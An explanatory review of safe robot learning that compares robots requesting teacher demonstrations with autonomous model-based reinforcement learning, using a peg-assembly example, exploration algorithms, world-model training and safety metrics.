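# Robots that ask a teacher: active learning from demonstrations and safer policies, compared with autonomous model-based reinforcement learning

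## What is being compared, and what does "safer" mean here?

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from data instead of from a program that an engineer wrote for that skill. A robot using reinforcement learning gets these data from its own trials. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm shifts its behaviour towards actions that earned more reward. In learning from demonstration, a person, called the teacher, performs the task while the robot records. Active learning from demonstration combines the two methods by letting the robot practise alone until a test in its program determines that it should stop and call the teacher.

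The alternative is autonomous model-based reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans with those predictions, without a teacher to ask. Supporters of asking a teacher argue that it produces safer robots. Whether they are right depends a good deal on whether "safer" refers to training or to use, because a robot can be safe in one and dangerous in the other.

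### A robot arm and a peg that rolls away

The running example comes from Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, in *Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning*. A robot arm assembles the Cranfield benchmark, a standard industrial test piece. Square pegs go in before a part called the separator, the shaft goes in before the pendulum, and the front faceplate goes on last. The round pegs are the troublesome parts because they fall if the gripper holds them badly, and then often roll out of the arm's reach.

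A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here a list of facts such as "peg 1 is lying on the table" and "hole 2 is empty". An *action* is something the robot can do, such as "place peg 1 in hole 2". The *transition function* gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that placing a peg which is lying down works 70% of the time and sends the peg rolling away 30% of the time. The *reward* is a number attached to what happens, say 1 when the peg goes in and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π, assigns an action to every state, and its value is the reward it can expect to collect from a starting state s:

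$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_t \alpha^t R(s_t, a_t) \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

The discount factor α, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Placing the lying peg directly has a value of 0.7. Suppose the robot also has an action that stands the peg upright and never fails, after which placing it works 95% of the time. With α = 0.95, standing the peg up first has a value of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. That is the better policy, but a planner can choose only among the actions in its model, so a robot that has never learned to stand a peg upright will keep placing lying pegs and losing three in ten.

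A dead end is a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal. Which states are dead ends depends on the robot's abilities. Losing the peg is a dead end for a robot that can't retrieve it, even though a person could walk round the bench and pick it up. If the peg snaps, nobody can reach the goal.

The robot starts with no transition function. It acts, records the states before and after, updates its estimate of what the action does, plans with the new estimate, and acts again. This model-based loop uses trials efficiently, because each one improves a model that the planner can also use for later tasks. That matters because robots are slow. Martínez, Alenyà and Torras say in *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations* that a single high-level action takes several seconds or even minutes, and that learning from scratch takes hundreds of actions even for simple tasks.

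The robot takes some of those actions to find out what they do, which is called exploration. An attempt used to explore may not earn reward, so every reinforcement learning algorithm has to balance the two. On a real robot, exploration also risks losing the peg. Most exploration methods ignore this risk, according to García and Fernández (2015) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) argue in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that reinforcement learning needs bad actions as well as good ones, because it learns partly from penalties. Exploring less does not solve the problem. Martínez and colleagues point out that a robot that explores very little may never find the action that would keep it out of trouble, and then it falls into the same dead end repeatedly.

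### What a teacher can contribute

In the Barcelona group's system, the teacher names an action and the objects it applies to, then moves the robot's arm through it. The robot stores the motion, and its planner stores a triple of the state before, the action, and the state after. Martínez and colleagues use the same format for the robot's own trials, so a demonstration enters the model as one more experience. It is more useful than most because the teacher picked an action that leads towards the goal, and the robot may not have had that action before. A demonstration of a whole task is recorded as a sequence of these triples.

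The record of a demonstration doesn't include the teacher's reasons, and the robot's version may not be as safe as the original. Eder and colleagues cite a robot that learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. Its hand moved quite differently from the person's because its hand and grip were different. They conclude that engineers may have to repeat the safety assessment for the learned behaviour, even when the demonstration passed.

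Teachers take part in four ways:

- Demonstrations at the start. The teacher shows the task some number of times and leaves. The robot has no influence on what it sees.
- Requests for a demonstration. The robot stops and calls, and the teacher performs a suitable action.
- Requests for confirmation. The robot announces the action it is about to take. The teacher approves it or demonstrates a safer one.
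- Takeovers. The teacher watches and seizes control unasked. In the driving simulator of Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, the teacher sits with hands on a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over.

Only the two kinds of request are active learning, because the learner chooses what to ask about only in those cases. Roboticists also call requests "robot-gated" and takeovers "human-gated", as in the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Li and colleagues use "active" differently, for an imitation method that practises in the environment without making any requests.

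Requests and takeovers differ in who has to notice the danger. A takeover protects the robot only while somebody is watching, and García and Fernández doubt that constant monitoring is worth its time and cost in practice. Requests free the teacher to do something else, but safety then depends on the robot's test for when to ask, and the robot may ask too late, for example after a peg has rolled away.

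### Harm while learning, harm afterwards, and the teacher's time

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify by being safe in only one of them. A later survey, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), requires safety in both. It is better to measure the harm a robot does while learning separately from the harm its finished policy does. Teacher effort is a third quantity. It is a burden on the teacher rather than a kind of safety, but reducing the two harms often depends on it.

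The driving study by Li and colleagues shows how far these can diverge. Their takeover method, HACO, reached the destination in 83% of test episodes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with collisions subtracted from its reward, managed 82%. Safety violations per test episode were close as well, at 0.79 and 0.73. During training, though, HACO had about 30 violations and the other algorithm about 2,768. Anyone who looked only at the finished drivers would call it a draw. An earlier takeover method, HG-DAgger, had just 38 training violations and then succeeded in 4% of test episodes, so a gentle education guarantees very little about the result. (That last figure rests on a single run, and the reinforcement learning rival here was model-free: it learned which actions pay without learning to predict their effects.)

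Fast learning can hide the same problem. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) tracks how far each method exceeds its safety budget throughout training. The method with the best average learning efficiency also exceeded its budget by the most on seven of eight tasks.

For robots that ask a teacher, the line between learning and use is somewhat artificial. In *Active Learning of Manipulation Sequences*, Martínez, Alenyà and colleagues (2014) built a system with no separate learning and application phases, and the robot can plan with each new rule immediately. To measure the harm such a robot does after learning, an experimenter has to choose when learning ends and state whether the teacher still answers requests after that point.

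### Why a success rate is not enough

The figures in this table are invented. Four robots learn the peg assembly in different ways, and each then attempts it 100 times without help. "Damage" includes a lost peg.

| How the robot learned | Damage events while learning | Finished, no damage | Finished, with damage | Timed out, no damage | Unfinished, with damage | Teacher hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
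| Alone | 40 | 88 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Demonstrations at the start | 0 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| Requests | 5 | 84 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Teacher watching throughout | 1 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

The robot that learned alone and the robot that asked a teacher both have a success rate of 90%. The first had 40 accidents while learning and the second had 5, but now that both are trained, the first has accidents in 4 of every 100 assemblies and the second in 14. If all accidents are equally serious, the first robot's lower accident rate makes up for its 35 extra training accidents after 350 assemblies. A factory that uses a robot for the same task for years might therefore prefer the one that learned alone, but a workshop that teaches a new task every week would not.

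The other two robots both score 70%, but one is slow and has never hurt anything in testing, while the other does damage in 35 runs out of 100.

The benchmark *SafeStage* (2026) gives each run i two scores: S_i is 1 if the robot completed the task, and V_i is 1 if it broke the safety condition. The success rate is the average of S_i, so it counts a timeout and a snapped peg the same, as zero. The safe success rate is the average of S_i(1 − V_i), and the violation rate is the average of V_i. The robot that made requests had a success rate of 90%, a safe success rate of 84% and a violation rate of 14%.

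Real gaps between task success and safety can be much wider than the invented ones. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) added estimates of damage from force, heat and liquids to two household simulators and tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of trials, but did so without damage in only 4%. The paper also tested two sets of policies on a real arm, with 20 trials each. One set had learned from ordinary demonstrations, and the other from demonstrations with the damaging episodes removed. The completion rate was similar, at 70% and 75%, but unsafe behaviour fell from 75% of trials to 15%. The simulated damage depends on thresholds that people set by hand for each object, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution, but no plausible choice of threshold would make the success rate a good measure of safety here.

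The violation rate can also mislead, because a robot that does nothing commits no violations. To address this, the benchmark *MANIGUARD* (2026) also counts violations among only the runs in which the arm touched a relevant object. A robot with a teacher can also keep its violation rate low by calling for help at every step. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends publishing success, completion time and the burden of intervention together.

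Comparing safety also requires a definition of harm. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) argues that counting every contact as harm is too strict, because a robot often cannot do its job without touching neighbouring objects. In the peg task, knocking the separator off the bench should count as harm, but brushing against it probably shouldn't.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

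A safety comparison first needs to account for how long each robot trains. In the driving study, the reinforcement learning algorithm trained for a million steps and HACO for 30,000. Reinforcement learning led to about 2.8 violations per thousand steps, against 1.0 for HACO, a much smaller gap than in the totals. A comparison should give both the total, which counts the violations incurred in training a competent driver, and the rate, which measures how dangerous an hour of training is.

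Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. Li and colleagues gave the reinforcement learning algorithms a hand-written reward and a penalty for collisions. HACO received neither but could draw on a person's judgement, and HG-DAgger also had an hour of recorded driving to learn from.

Differences in the actions available to each robot are easy to overlook. Suppose the teacher shows one robot how to stand a peg upright, and an autonomous robot without that action does worse. The experiment has then compared two lists of actions as much as two ways of learning, because a robot cannot discover through exploration an action it has no means of trying. An experimenter can give both robots the full list, or can say openly that supplying new actions is part of the teacher's role. These are both defensible choices that answer different questions.

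The test conditions have to match too, because small differences can spoil a result. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions after somebody reorganised the laboratory. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two called it a failure and one a success. They recommend writing down the success criteria before testing, matching the starting positions, and alternating the policies so that the evaluator does not know which one is running.

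Human hours are the condition that matters most for robots that ask, and the easiest to undercount. HACO's teacher was in control for about 8,300 of the 30,000 steps, or 28%, but had to watch for the whole 50 minutes. Some requests also require more of the teacher than others. Approving an action takes a moment, while giving a demonstration requires someone who can operate the arm. The autonomous robot needs human labour too, because someone has to write its reward function and list of actions, and retrieve the peg when it falls under the bench.

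## How does autonomous model-based learning run into irreversible failures, and how far can it protect itself?

A robot that learns alone has to decide when it has tried an action often enough to trust its predictions of the action's effects. The standard algorithms decide by counting trials, and they have strong mathematical guarantees. They also direct the robot to try untried actions, which works well unless an action does irreversible damage, such as snapping a peg.

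### Counting trials

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced an algorithm called E3, for "explicit explore or exploit". For each state s and action a, it keeps a count κ(s, a) of the robot's trials. A state becomes *known* once the robot has tried every action there at least ζ times, where ζ is the known-state threshold. The robot then chooses its next action as follows:

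1. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. In a known state, it plans with a model that lumps everything unknown into one imaginary state, which pays no reward and has no exit. If the resulting plan is good enough, the robot follows it.
3. If the plan is not good enough, the robot plans again with different rewards. Now the imaginary state pays the maximum and the known states pay nothing, so the robot heads for the unknown.

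A robot therefore seeks out untested actions only until it has a satisfactory plan. The rule doesn't distinguish untested actions that might help from those that might end the task.

Kearns and Singh prove that the robot always has either a near-optimal plan that stays within the known states or a useful plan for leaving them. Let G be the most reward it could collect in T steps, and suppose that every plan confined to known states falls short of the best possible return by more than some amount β. The missing reward must come from paths that leave the known states, and each such path is worth at most G, so the best policy leaves the known states with probability at least β/G. The robot can therefore find a plan that reaches an unknown state fairly soon, but the proof does not require that it can get back.

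R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz also published in 2002, uses a single model. *Exploration in Relational Domains for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lang, Toussaint and Kersting, 2012) describes how its planner assumes that any insufficiently tested action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward at every step forever. Researchers call this "optimism in the face of uncertainty". In the peg example, with a maximum reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.95, the planner values an untested action at 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19, while standing the peg up and then placing it is worth about 0.90. The robot will therefore try pushing the peg sideways, squeezing it harder and dropping it from a height before it settles for the plan that works.

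### What the guarantees leave out

Both algorithms find near-optimal behaviour in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. A robot can still wreck its workpiece under this guarantee, because Lang and colleagues count a step against the algorithm only if the robot's expected return falls more than ε short of the best return available *from its current state*. Once the last peg has rolled out of reach, the best available return is zero, so the robot's return of zero counts as optimal. The lost peg therefore counts against the algorithm only on the steps that led to the loss.

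Kearns and Singh note that a learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes" when its score is an average over a long run. Their main proof for that case assumes that no early move can affect the long-run average, and they extend it to other environments by redefining the best performance that anyone can expect. With discounted rewards, they guarantee only a good policy from whatever state the learner has reached.

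The threshold is a further difficulty. The value of ζ that Kearns and Singh need for their proof is of the order of

$$\left(\frac{N\,T\,G}{\varepsilon}\right)^4 \mathrm{Var}_{\max}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where N is the number of states, Var_max is the largest variance of the rewards, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Doubling the number of states multiplies the required trials of *each* action in *each* state by sixteen. No robot could do this, so in practice engineers pick a small ζ and give up the guarantee.

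### One count for similar situations

Even a small ζ is impractical if the robot counts every state separately, because a robot that had learned to grip one round peg would have to learn again from scratch for the next. Lang and colleagues' algorithm REX, the "relational explorer", pools the counts of similar situations. In their example, a household robot that has opened one or two bathroom taps should then spend less effort exploring the others.

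REX gets its idea of similarity from rules that it learns from its trials. One such rule covers grabbing a ball that lies on a cube: with probability 0.7 the ball ends up in the hand, with probability 0.2 it falls on the table, and with probability 0.1 something else happens. Every grab that fits the rule's conditions adds to one shared count, whichever ball and cube are involved. REX then explores as E3 or R-MAX would, using the shared counts. In simulated robot manipulation and in problems from a planning competition, it did better than methods that could not generalise over objects. Its theoretical guarantee requires an ideal rule learner and a near-perfect planner, and the working system has neither. (Martínez and colleagues later added requests for demonstrations to REX and called the result REX-D.)

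Pooling should reduce breakages a good deal, since the robot needs ζ trials of a risky action in total instead of ζ for each object. But the learned rules tend not to describe accidents, because accidents are mostly rare and complicated outcomes. The rule learner scores a set of rules by how well they predict the robot's trials, minus a penalty for complexity. It puts rare or complicated outcomes into a "something else happens" category when describing them would add more to the penalty than to the predictive score. Lang and colleagues give the example of a robot that grabs a cube and pushes all the other objects off the table. They regard leaving out such outcomes as a strength, and it does help keep the rules compact.

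### The road without spare tyres

Triangle Tireworld, a planning problem from Little and Thiébaux (2007), shows how a robot can learn the wrong lesson from too few trials. A car has to reach a goal town, and each move may cause a flat tyre. The driver can change the tyre if there is a spare in the car or in the town, but otherwise the car has reached a dead end. Spares are available on the longer road but not on the direct one. *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* (Ng and Petrick) uses a version in which a move causes a flat with probability 0.5.

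If the probability of a flat is lower, at 0.35 per move, and the short road takes four moves, the car gets through with probability 0.65³, or about 27%, because a flat on arrival at the goal does no harm. If the long road takes eight moves but has a spare at every stop, the car always gets through.

A robot that drives the car with a threshold of 2 and pools all moves into one count has a probability of 0.65², about 0.42, of making its first two moves without a flat. If that happens, it treats moving as a "known" action that never damages a tyre. Its planner then predicts that both roads are safe and picks the shorter one, which strands the car on 73% of trips.

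Whether the robot ever recovers depends partly on whether its algorithm keeps revising a prediction once the count reaches ζ. If it stops, the robot will take the short road for ever. If it continues, flats soon enter the model, but the robot meets them in towns without spares. It may try to change the tyre there, fail twice, and conclude that changing a tyre does nothing. With no remedy for flats, the planner minimises the number of moves, so it still picks the short road. The robot therefore never has a flat where a spare is available, and never learns to change a tyre.

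Optimism would help here, because a robot that counted "changing a tyre with a spare at hand" separately would treat it as untested and drive down the long road to try it. The trouble in Tireworld comes from actions that the robot wrongly treats as known, whereas in the peg task it comes from the robot being drawn to unknown ones.

No choice of the threshold ζ makes a robot both quick to learn and careful. Raising it makes the robot less likely to miss a danger, but requires more trials, which can do more damage. With ζ = 5, the chance that the robot sees no flat drops to 12%, and with ζ = 10 to about 1%. But in ten trials of placing a lying peg, the robot loses three pegs on average. Ten trials can also miss rarer failures. If an action breaks something once in a hundred trials, the robot will see no damage in ten trials 90% of the time.

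### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example which shows that no exploration rule can avoid irreversible failures, at least for a robot that starts with no relevant knowledge. The robot faces two actions. One leads to a high-reward state ("Heaven") and the other to a low-reward state ("Hell"), and the robot can never leave either.

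Suppose two worlds differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. The robot has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so any algorithm takes action 1 with the same probability p in both. The robot therefore ends in Hell with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other, and at least one of these is a half or more. Trying an action would reveal which world the robot is in, but too late for it to use the answer. Refusing to act doesn't help either, because the robot then never reaches Heaven.

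Any theorem that guarantees good results must therefore make an extra assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the usual assumptions into three groups. Most theorems assume that the robot can recover from every error, for example because somebody periodically resets it to the start. Some assume that the robot is given knowledge in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy that is already safe. A few assume that the robot can ask for help, and Plaut and colleagues prove what it can achieve that way.

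The reset assumption deserves some suspicion in robotics, because a workbench does not reset itself as a simulator does.

The two-door example is arguably too pessimistic about autonomous learning, because real robots rarely face choices with nothing to distinguish them. A robot that has lost one round peg may handle the next one more carefully, and a robot that can predict the loss can avoid it. Autonomous robots can try to prevent such losses by learning from past dead ends, planning under a safety limit, or practising in a learned simulator.

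### Learning from dead ends

Ng and Petrick's method keeps a list of situations and actions that have led to dead ends, and stops the robot from repeating them. The simplest version prevents only exact repetition, so Ng and Petrick add two improvements.

The first is to replace particular objects with variables. "Driving from town 1 to town 2 with no spare in either" becomes "driving to any town without a spare, with no spare in the car". One accident then rules out many others, including accidents in new problems with different maps.

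The other improvement is to look further back for the mistake. Suppose the car starts in town A. On its first trip it drives to B and then to C, where it gets a flat and is stuck. The robot forbids the move from B to C. On its second trip it drives from A to B to D, changes a tyre there, drives on to C, and gets stuck again. Forbidding the move from D to C would be useless, because the only road from D leads to C. The algorithm works backwards through every point at which the robot had only one option, to town A, where it had a choice. After these two failures, it forbids the move from A to B, so the robot takes the other road from A.

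With both improvements, the robot needed only a few episodes to find the best policy in a Tireworld problem with 2⁵⁹ possible states. When Ng and Petrick gave it the list from a smaller Tireworld problem, it found the best policy almost at once. This is good evidence that a robot can learn about dead ends without a teacher, and cheaply if the dead ends resemble one another. (The underlying learner in these tests was model-free, but the list can be attached to other reinforcement learning algorithms too.)

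Penalizing accidents, the more obvious remedy, can backfire. In Ng and Petrick's other test problem, a mobile robot has to inspect objects, and each move has an 8% chance of leaving its battery low. If the robot doesn't then return to its dock immediately, it is stranded. With a penalty for getting stranded, the robot sometimes learned to avoid moving altogether and repeatedly docked and undocked instead.

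The method has to cause an irreversible failure before it can forbid anything. This is fine in a simulated car, but a robot arm might break a few fixtures in "a few episodes", and another whenever it meets a new kind of dead end. Ng and Petrick also assume that some policy avoids dead ends with certainty, because the list forbids any action that has ever led to one, however rarely. If even a well-placed peg snaps once in a thousand attempts, the robot would eventually have to forbid placing pegs.

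### Planning under a safety limit

Most recent work replaces symbolic rules with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe, or a compressed version of it, after a given action. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* recounts that the Dreamer algorithm trained policies on sequences generated by such a network, and that DayDreamer brought world-model learning to physical robots. To serve as a safety method, the network must also predict harm, which neither Dreamer nor DayDreamer necessarily does.

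A good example is SPOWL, from *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025). Its world model predicts both reward and *cost*, a number that measures safety violations. SPOWL also trains a policy to keep cost close to zero. At each step, it simulates many three-step action sequences and keeps those with predicted reward at least as high, and predicted cost at most as high, as the policy's own average. The robot takes the planned action only if its predicted reward and cost are also no worse than those of the policy's action.

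This moving standard replaces a fixed limit, which was hard to set because the robot explored too little to learn anything when the limit was low, and violations rose steeply when it was high. Latyshev and colleagues point out that even a limit of one violation per three-step plan permits about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

SPOWL was tested on simulated robots that have to reach targets while avoiding hazards. The table shows two of the seven tasks, one with a simple "point" robot and one with a walking robot called Ant. TD-MPC2 is a similar world-model method that ignores cost, and SafeDreamer is an earlier safe world-model method. The last column is the published average cost per training step multiplied by the five million training steps.

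| Task | Method | Reward per episode | Cost per episode after training | Total cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| Point | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |
| Point | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| Ant | SPOWL | 38.9 | 2.0 | 137,500 |
| Ant | TD-MPC2 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 341,000 |
| Ant | SafeDreamer | 0.2 | 0 | 109,000 |

SPOWL's finished policies are impressive. On the point task, they remove 97% of the cost while giving up almost no reward. SafeDreamer's perfect safety record with Ant is less impressive because its robot earned hardly any reward.

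SPOWL is the clearest case in the recent literature of an autonomous learner that is safe in use but unsafe in training. It cut the total cost during training by about three quarters on the point task and by 60% with Ant, but that still left tens of thousands of units of cost, more than a physical robot could tolerate. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training and explain that they are hard to avoid because the robot has to encounter some danger to learn an accurate model of it.

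### Practising in a world model

If the real world is too dangerous to practise in, the robot can practise inside the world model. Two systems from 2026 do this with real arms. Both start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy in a world model that generates video, so no real arm moves during training. The policy starts with a single photograph and an instruction, and the world model generates what the camera would see as the policy acts, for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, judges from the video whether the policy completed the task, and reinforcement learning makes the successful actions more likely. The next table gives success rates on a real arm for the policy before practice, after practice in a conventional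 simulator, and after practice in the world model.

| Task | Before practice | Conventional simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

These large gains came from imagined practice, which could not break anything. When the policy practised on a picture of the actual test scene, its success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, although it generally got worse at the other tasks. Sharma and colleagues report success rates but not collisions or damage, so their results support imagined practice as a safe way to train but don't show whether the trained policy acts more safely.

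*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses that with a second network that predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The policy tries each task 16 times in the world model. Each attempt i gets a reward score $\hat{A}^r_i$ and a cost score $\hat{A}^c_i$, which say how far it lies above or below the group's average, and the policy learns from the combination

$$\hat{A}_i = \hat{A}^r_i - \eta\,\hat{A}^c_i$$

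The weight η rises when the group's average predicted cost is above a limit of 0.2 and falls when it is below, so the engineers don't have to guess how much reward to subtract for a collision.

In simulation, *SafeDojo*'s policy completed 53% of tasks without a collision, up from 39% before practice. SafeVLA, a safe learning method without a world model, reached 45%. When the obstacles were in new places, the two were nearly equal, at 49.6% for *SafeDojo* and 49.5% for SafeVLA. On real arms, with ten trials on each of five tasks, *SafeDojo* reached 70% safe success and SafeVLA 36%.

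SafeDojo's advantage is smaller when measured by violation rate. Averaged over the 16 simulated tasks in the original layout, SafeDojo's policy collided in 27% of episodes, SafeVLA's in 29%, and the policy before practice in 36%. Most of SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA therefore came from finishing more tasks. A separate safety filter, which overrides dangerous movements while the robot is running, reduced collisions to about 19% but also reduced task success to 32%.

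The same experiments tested WoVR, a method that practices in a world model without a safety signal. Practice raised its success rate on the real tasks from 20% to 66%, but two thirds of those successes involved a collision, and it completed only 22% of the tasks without touching the obstacle. Practice makes a robot better at whatever the score rewards, so if collisions don't affect the score, the robot can learn to use them as a shortcut.

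### Where the risk goes

Practising inside a world model avoids accidents during practice, but some of the risk moves elsewhere, starting with the data. A world model can predict only the kinds of accident that its data allow it to infer. If no peg rolls away in the data, the model will probably predict that pegs stay put. SafeDojo learned from 1,500 recorded episodes for each of its four groups of simulated tasks. Half of these episodes, 3,000 in total, contained collisions, but they were recorded in a conventional simulator, so nothing needed repair. For the real arms, SafeDojo used only collision-free recordings and relied on what it had learned from the simulated collisions carrying over. This seems to have worked well for a box on a table. It is less clear that it would work for a fragile part, because the simulator has to model breakage accurately, and SafeDojo's labels record only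 whether contact occurred, not its force.

Errors in the model can accumulate over a long imagined sequence, and planning makes them worse because an optimiser tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the model mistakes a dangerous shortcut for a safe one only 1% of the time. If the planner considers 100 dangerous shortcuts, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If shortcuts also look faster, the planner will choose that one. SPOWL's comparison between plan and policy is a sensible defence, but it scores both with the same learned estimates of reward and cost, so an error in those estimates can defeat it. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics", and recommend rigorous safety checks before anyone uses them where safety matters.

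The remaining risks appear when the robot is put to work. In one analysis, SafeDojo's trained policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half its budget, yet it collided in more than a quarter of simulated test episodes. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a robot can clearly meet its safety limit in its model's predictions and still be unsafe. Improving the model may also require more real trials. Sharma and colleagues recorded about 100 real attempts at each of their four tasks to correct their world model, which then raised success at closing the drawer to 95%. The robot had practised beforehand, but these attempts still carried the ordinary risks of exploration.

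A teacher can also show the system what danger looks like inside a learned simulator, where no one is at risk. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a user drives a simulated car for a few minutes and may leave the road on purpose. The user then compares pairs of clips and says which is better and whether safety was the reason. The system learns a reward from these answers and plans with it. However, Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that a car trained safely in a simulator can still do unsafe things on the road if the learned reward misses a safety requirement.

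### How autonomous are these systems?

All of these systems depend on people to some extent, but the ones that learned without demonstrations ran their tests in simulation.

| System | Tests | What people supplied | Demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX (Lang and colleagues) | Simulation | Reward, list of actions, vocabulary for describing states | No |
| Dead-end list (Ng and Petrick) | Simulation | Reward, list of actions, conditions under which each action is possible | No |
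| SPOWL (Latyshev and colleagues) | Simulation | Reward and cost functions | No |
| World-Gymnast (Sharma and colleagues) | Real arm | Expert recordings for the starting policy, robot recordings for the world model | Yes |
| *SafeDojo* | Simulation and real arms | Collision-free demonstrations, labelled examples of collisions | Yes |

The two systems with real arms deliberately started from demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues say that this kind of reinforcement learning needs a reasonably competent policy to begin with. If every imagined attempt fails, they all get the same score, and the policy has nothing to learn from. SafeDojo used 50 demonstrations per task for the real arms.

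In Plaut and colleagues' terms, these robots escape the Heaven or Hell problem because they have prior knowledge, much of it from teachers. Their results are still a serious challenge to robots that ask for help, because a robot can practice in a world model without a teacher available. The results suggest that a robot may not need a teacher after the initial teaching, but they can't show that it would do well with no teacher at all.

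## What do demonstrations buy when the robot does not choose them?

Demonstrations given at the start are the easiest kind of teaching to organise, because the teacher can leave before the robot starts to practise, but the teacher has to guess what the robot will need. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a robot taught this way can match its teacher without ever exploring on purpose. They were working on autonomous helicopters, which could easily crash if an algorithm like E3 steered them towards whatever it had not tested.

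### Learning without deliberate exploration

Their method is short:

1. The teacher performs the task a number of times. The robot records the states and actions and estimates the teacher's average total reward.
2. The robot fits a model to all the data it has so far.
3. It computes a policy that is (nearly) the best possible according to that model.
4. It runs the policy on the real system for several trials. If the average reward is at least the teacher's minus α/2, it stops. Otherwise it adds the trials to its data and returns to step 2.

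Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, the final policy's expected reward is at most α below the teacher's and the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof covers systems with finitely many states and a class of continuous systems that includes their helicopter model.

The proof depends on the Simulation Lemma, which limits how badly a model can misjudge a policy. Let U be the total reward that the policy really collects on average in an episode of H steps, and Û the total that the model predicts. Suppose that the model's probabilities are accurate to within ε for a certain set of states and actions, and that the policy stays inside this set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − η. If no single reward exceeds Rmax, then

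$$|U - \hat{U}| \le H^2 \varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

The first term covers small errors inside the set, and the second covers the chance of leaving it. With H = 10, ε = 0.001, η = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, each term is 0.1, so the prediction is off by at most 0.2 when the highest possible total is about 10. For an episode ten times as long, the limit rises to 11 out of about 100, because the first term grows with the square of the length. (These limits are pessimistic. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original version for discounted rewards is quite loose, and useless at many of the discount factors in common use.)

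The lemma means the model does not have to be accurate everywhere. After enough demonstrations, it is accurate wherever the teacher usually goes, so it predicts the teacher's score correctly. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it chose must have a predicted score at least as high, within the planner's small error. If the robot then does clearly worse than the teacher, the predicted score for its policy must have been too high. By the lemma, that policy must reach situations where the model is inaccurate, and the failed trials supply data about them. The number of errors to correct is limited, so the robot cannot keep failing forever.

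The teacher does not have to be good at the task. Abbeel and Ng point out in a footnote that the initial model only has to be accurate for one good policy, so bad demonstrations are enough if they visit good parts of the state space. In the peg task, a clumsy teacher might stand pegs up and then knock them over, and at other times place pegs that were already upright. With enough demonstrations of both, the robot could combine the two actions, standing a peg up and then placing it.

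*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) relaxes the assumption that the model can represent the true dynamics. Its guarantee requires only that some available model fits the data well and that the data resemble what a near-optimal policy would encounter. Human demonstrations are one practical source of such data.

### Does dropping exploration make the robot safe?

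Abbeel and Ng write that policies which simply aim for reward "tend to be more benign" than exploratory ones. They base this belief on experience, and the theorem does not cover it. Their helicopter first crashed when a human pilot, exploring its limits, pushed the sticks to their extremes and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air. None of the dozens of learned policies they had flown deliberately jerked the helicopter about like that. This suggests that exploration is dangerous whoever does it, but a helicopter can also crash because its model is wrong.

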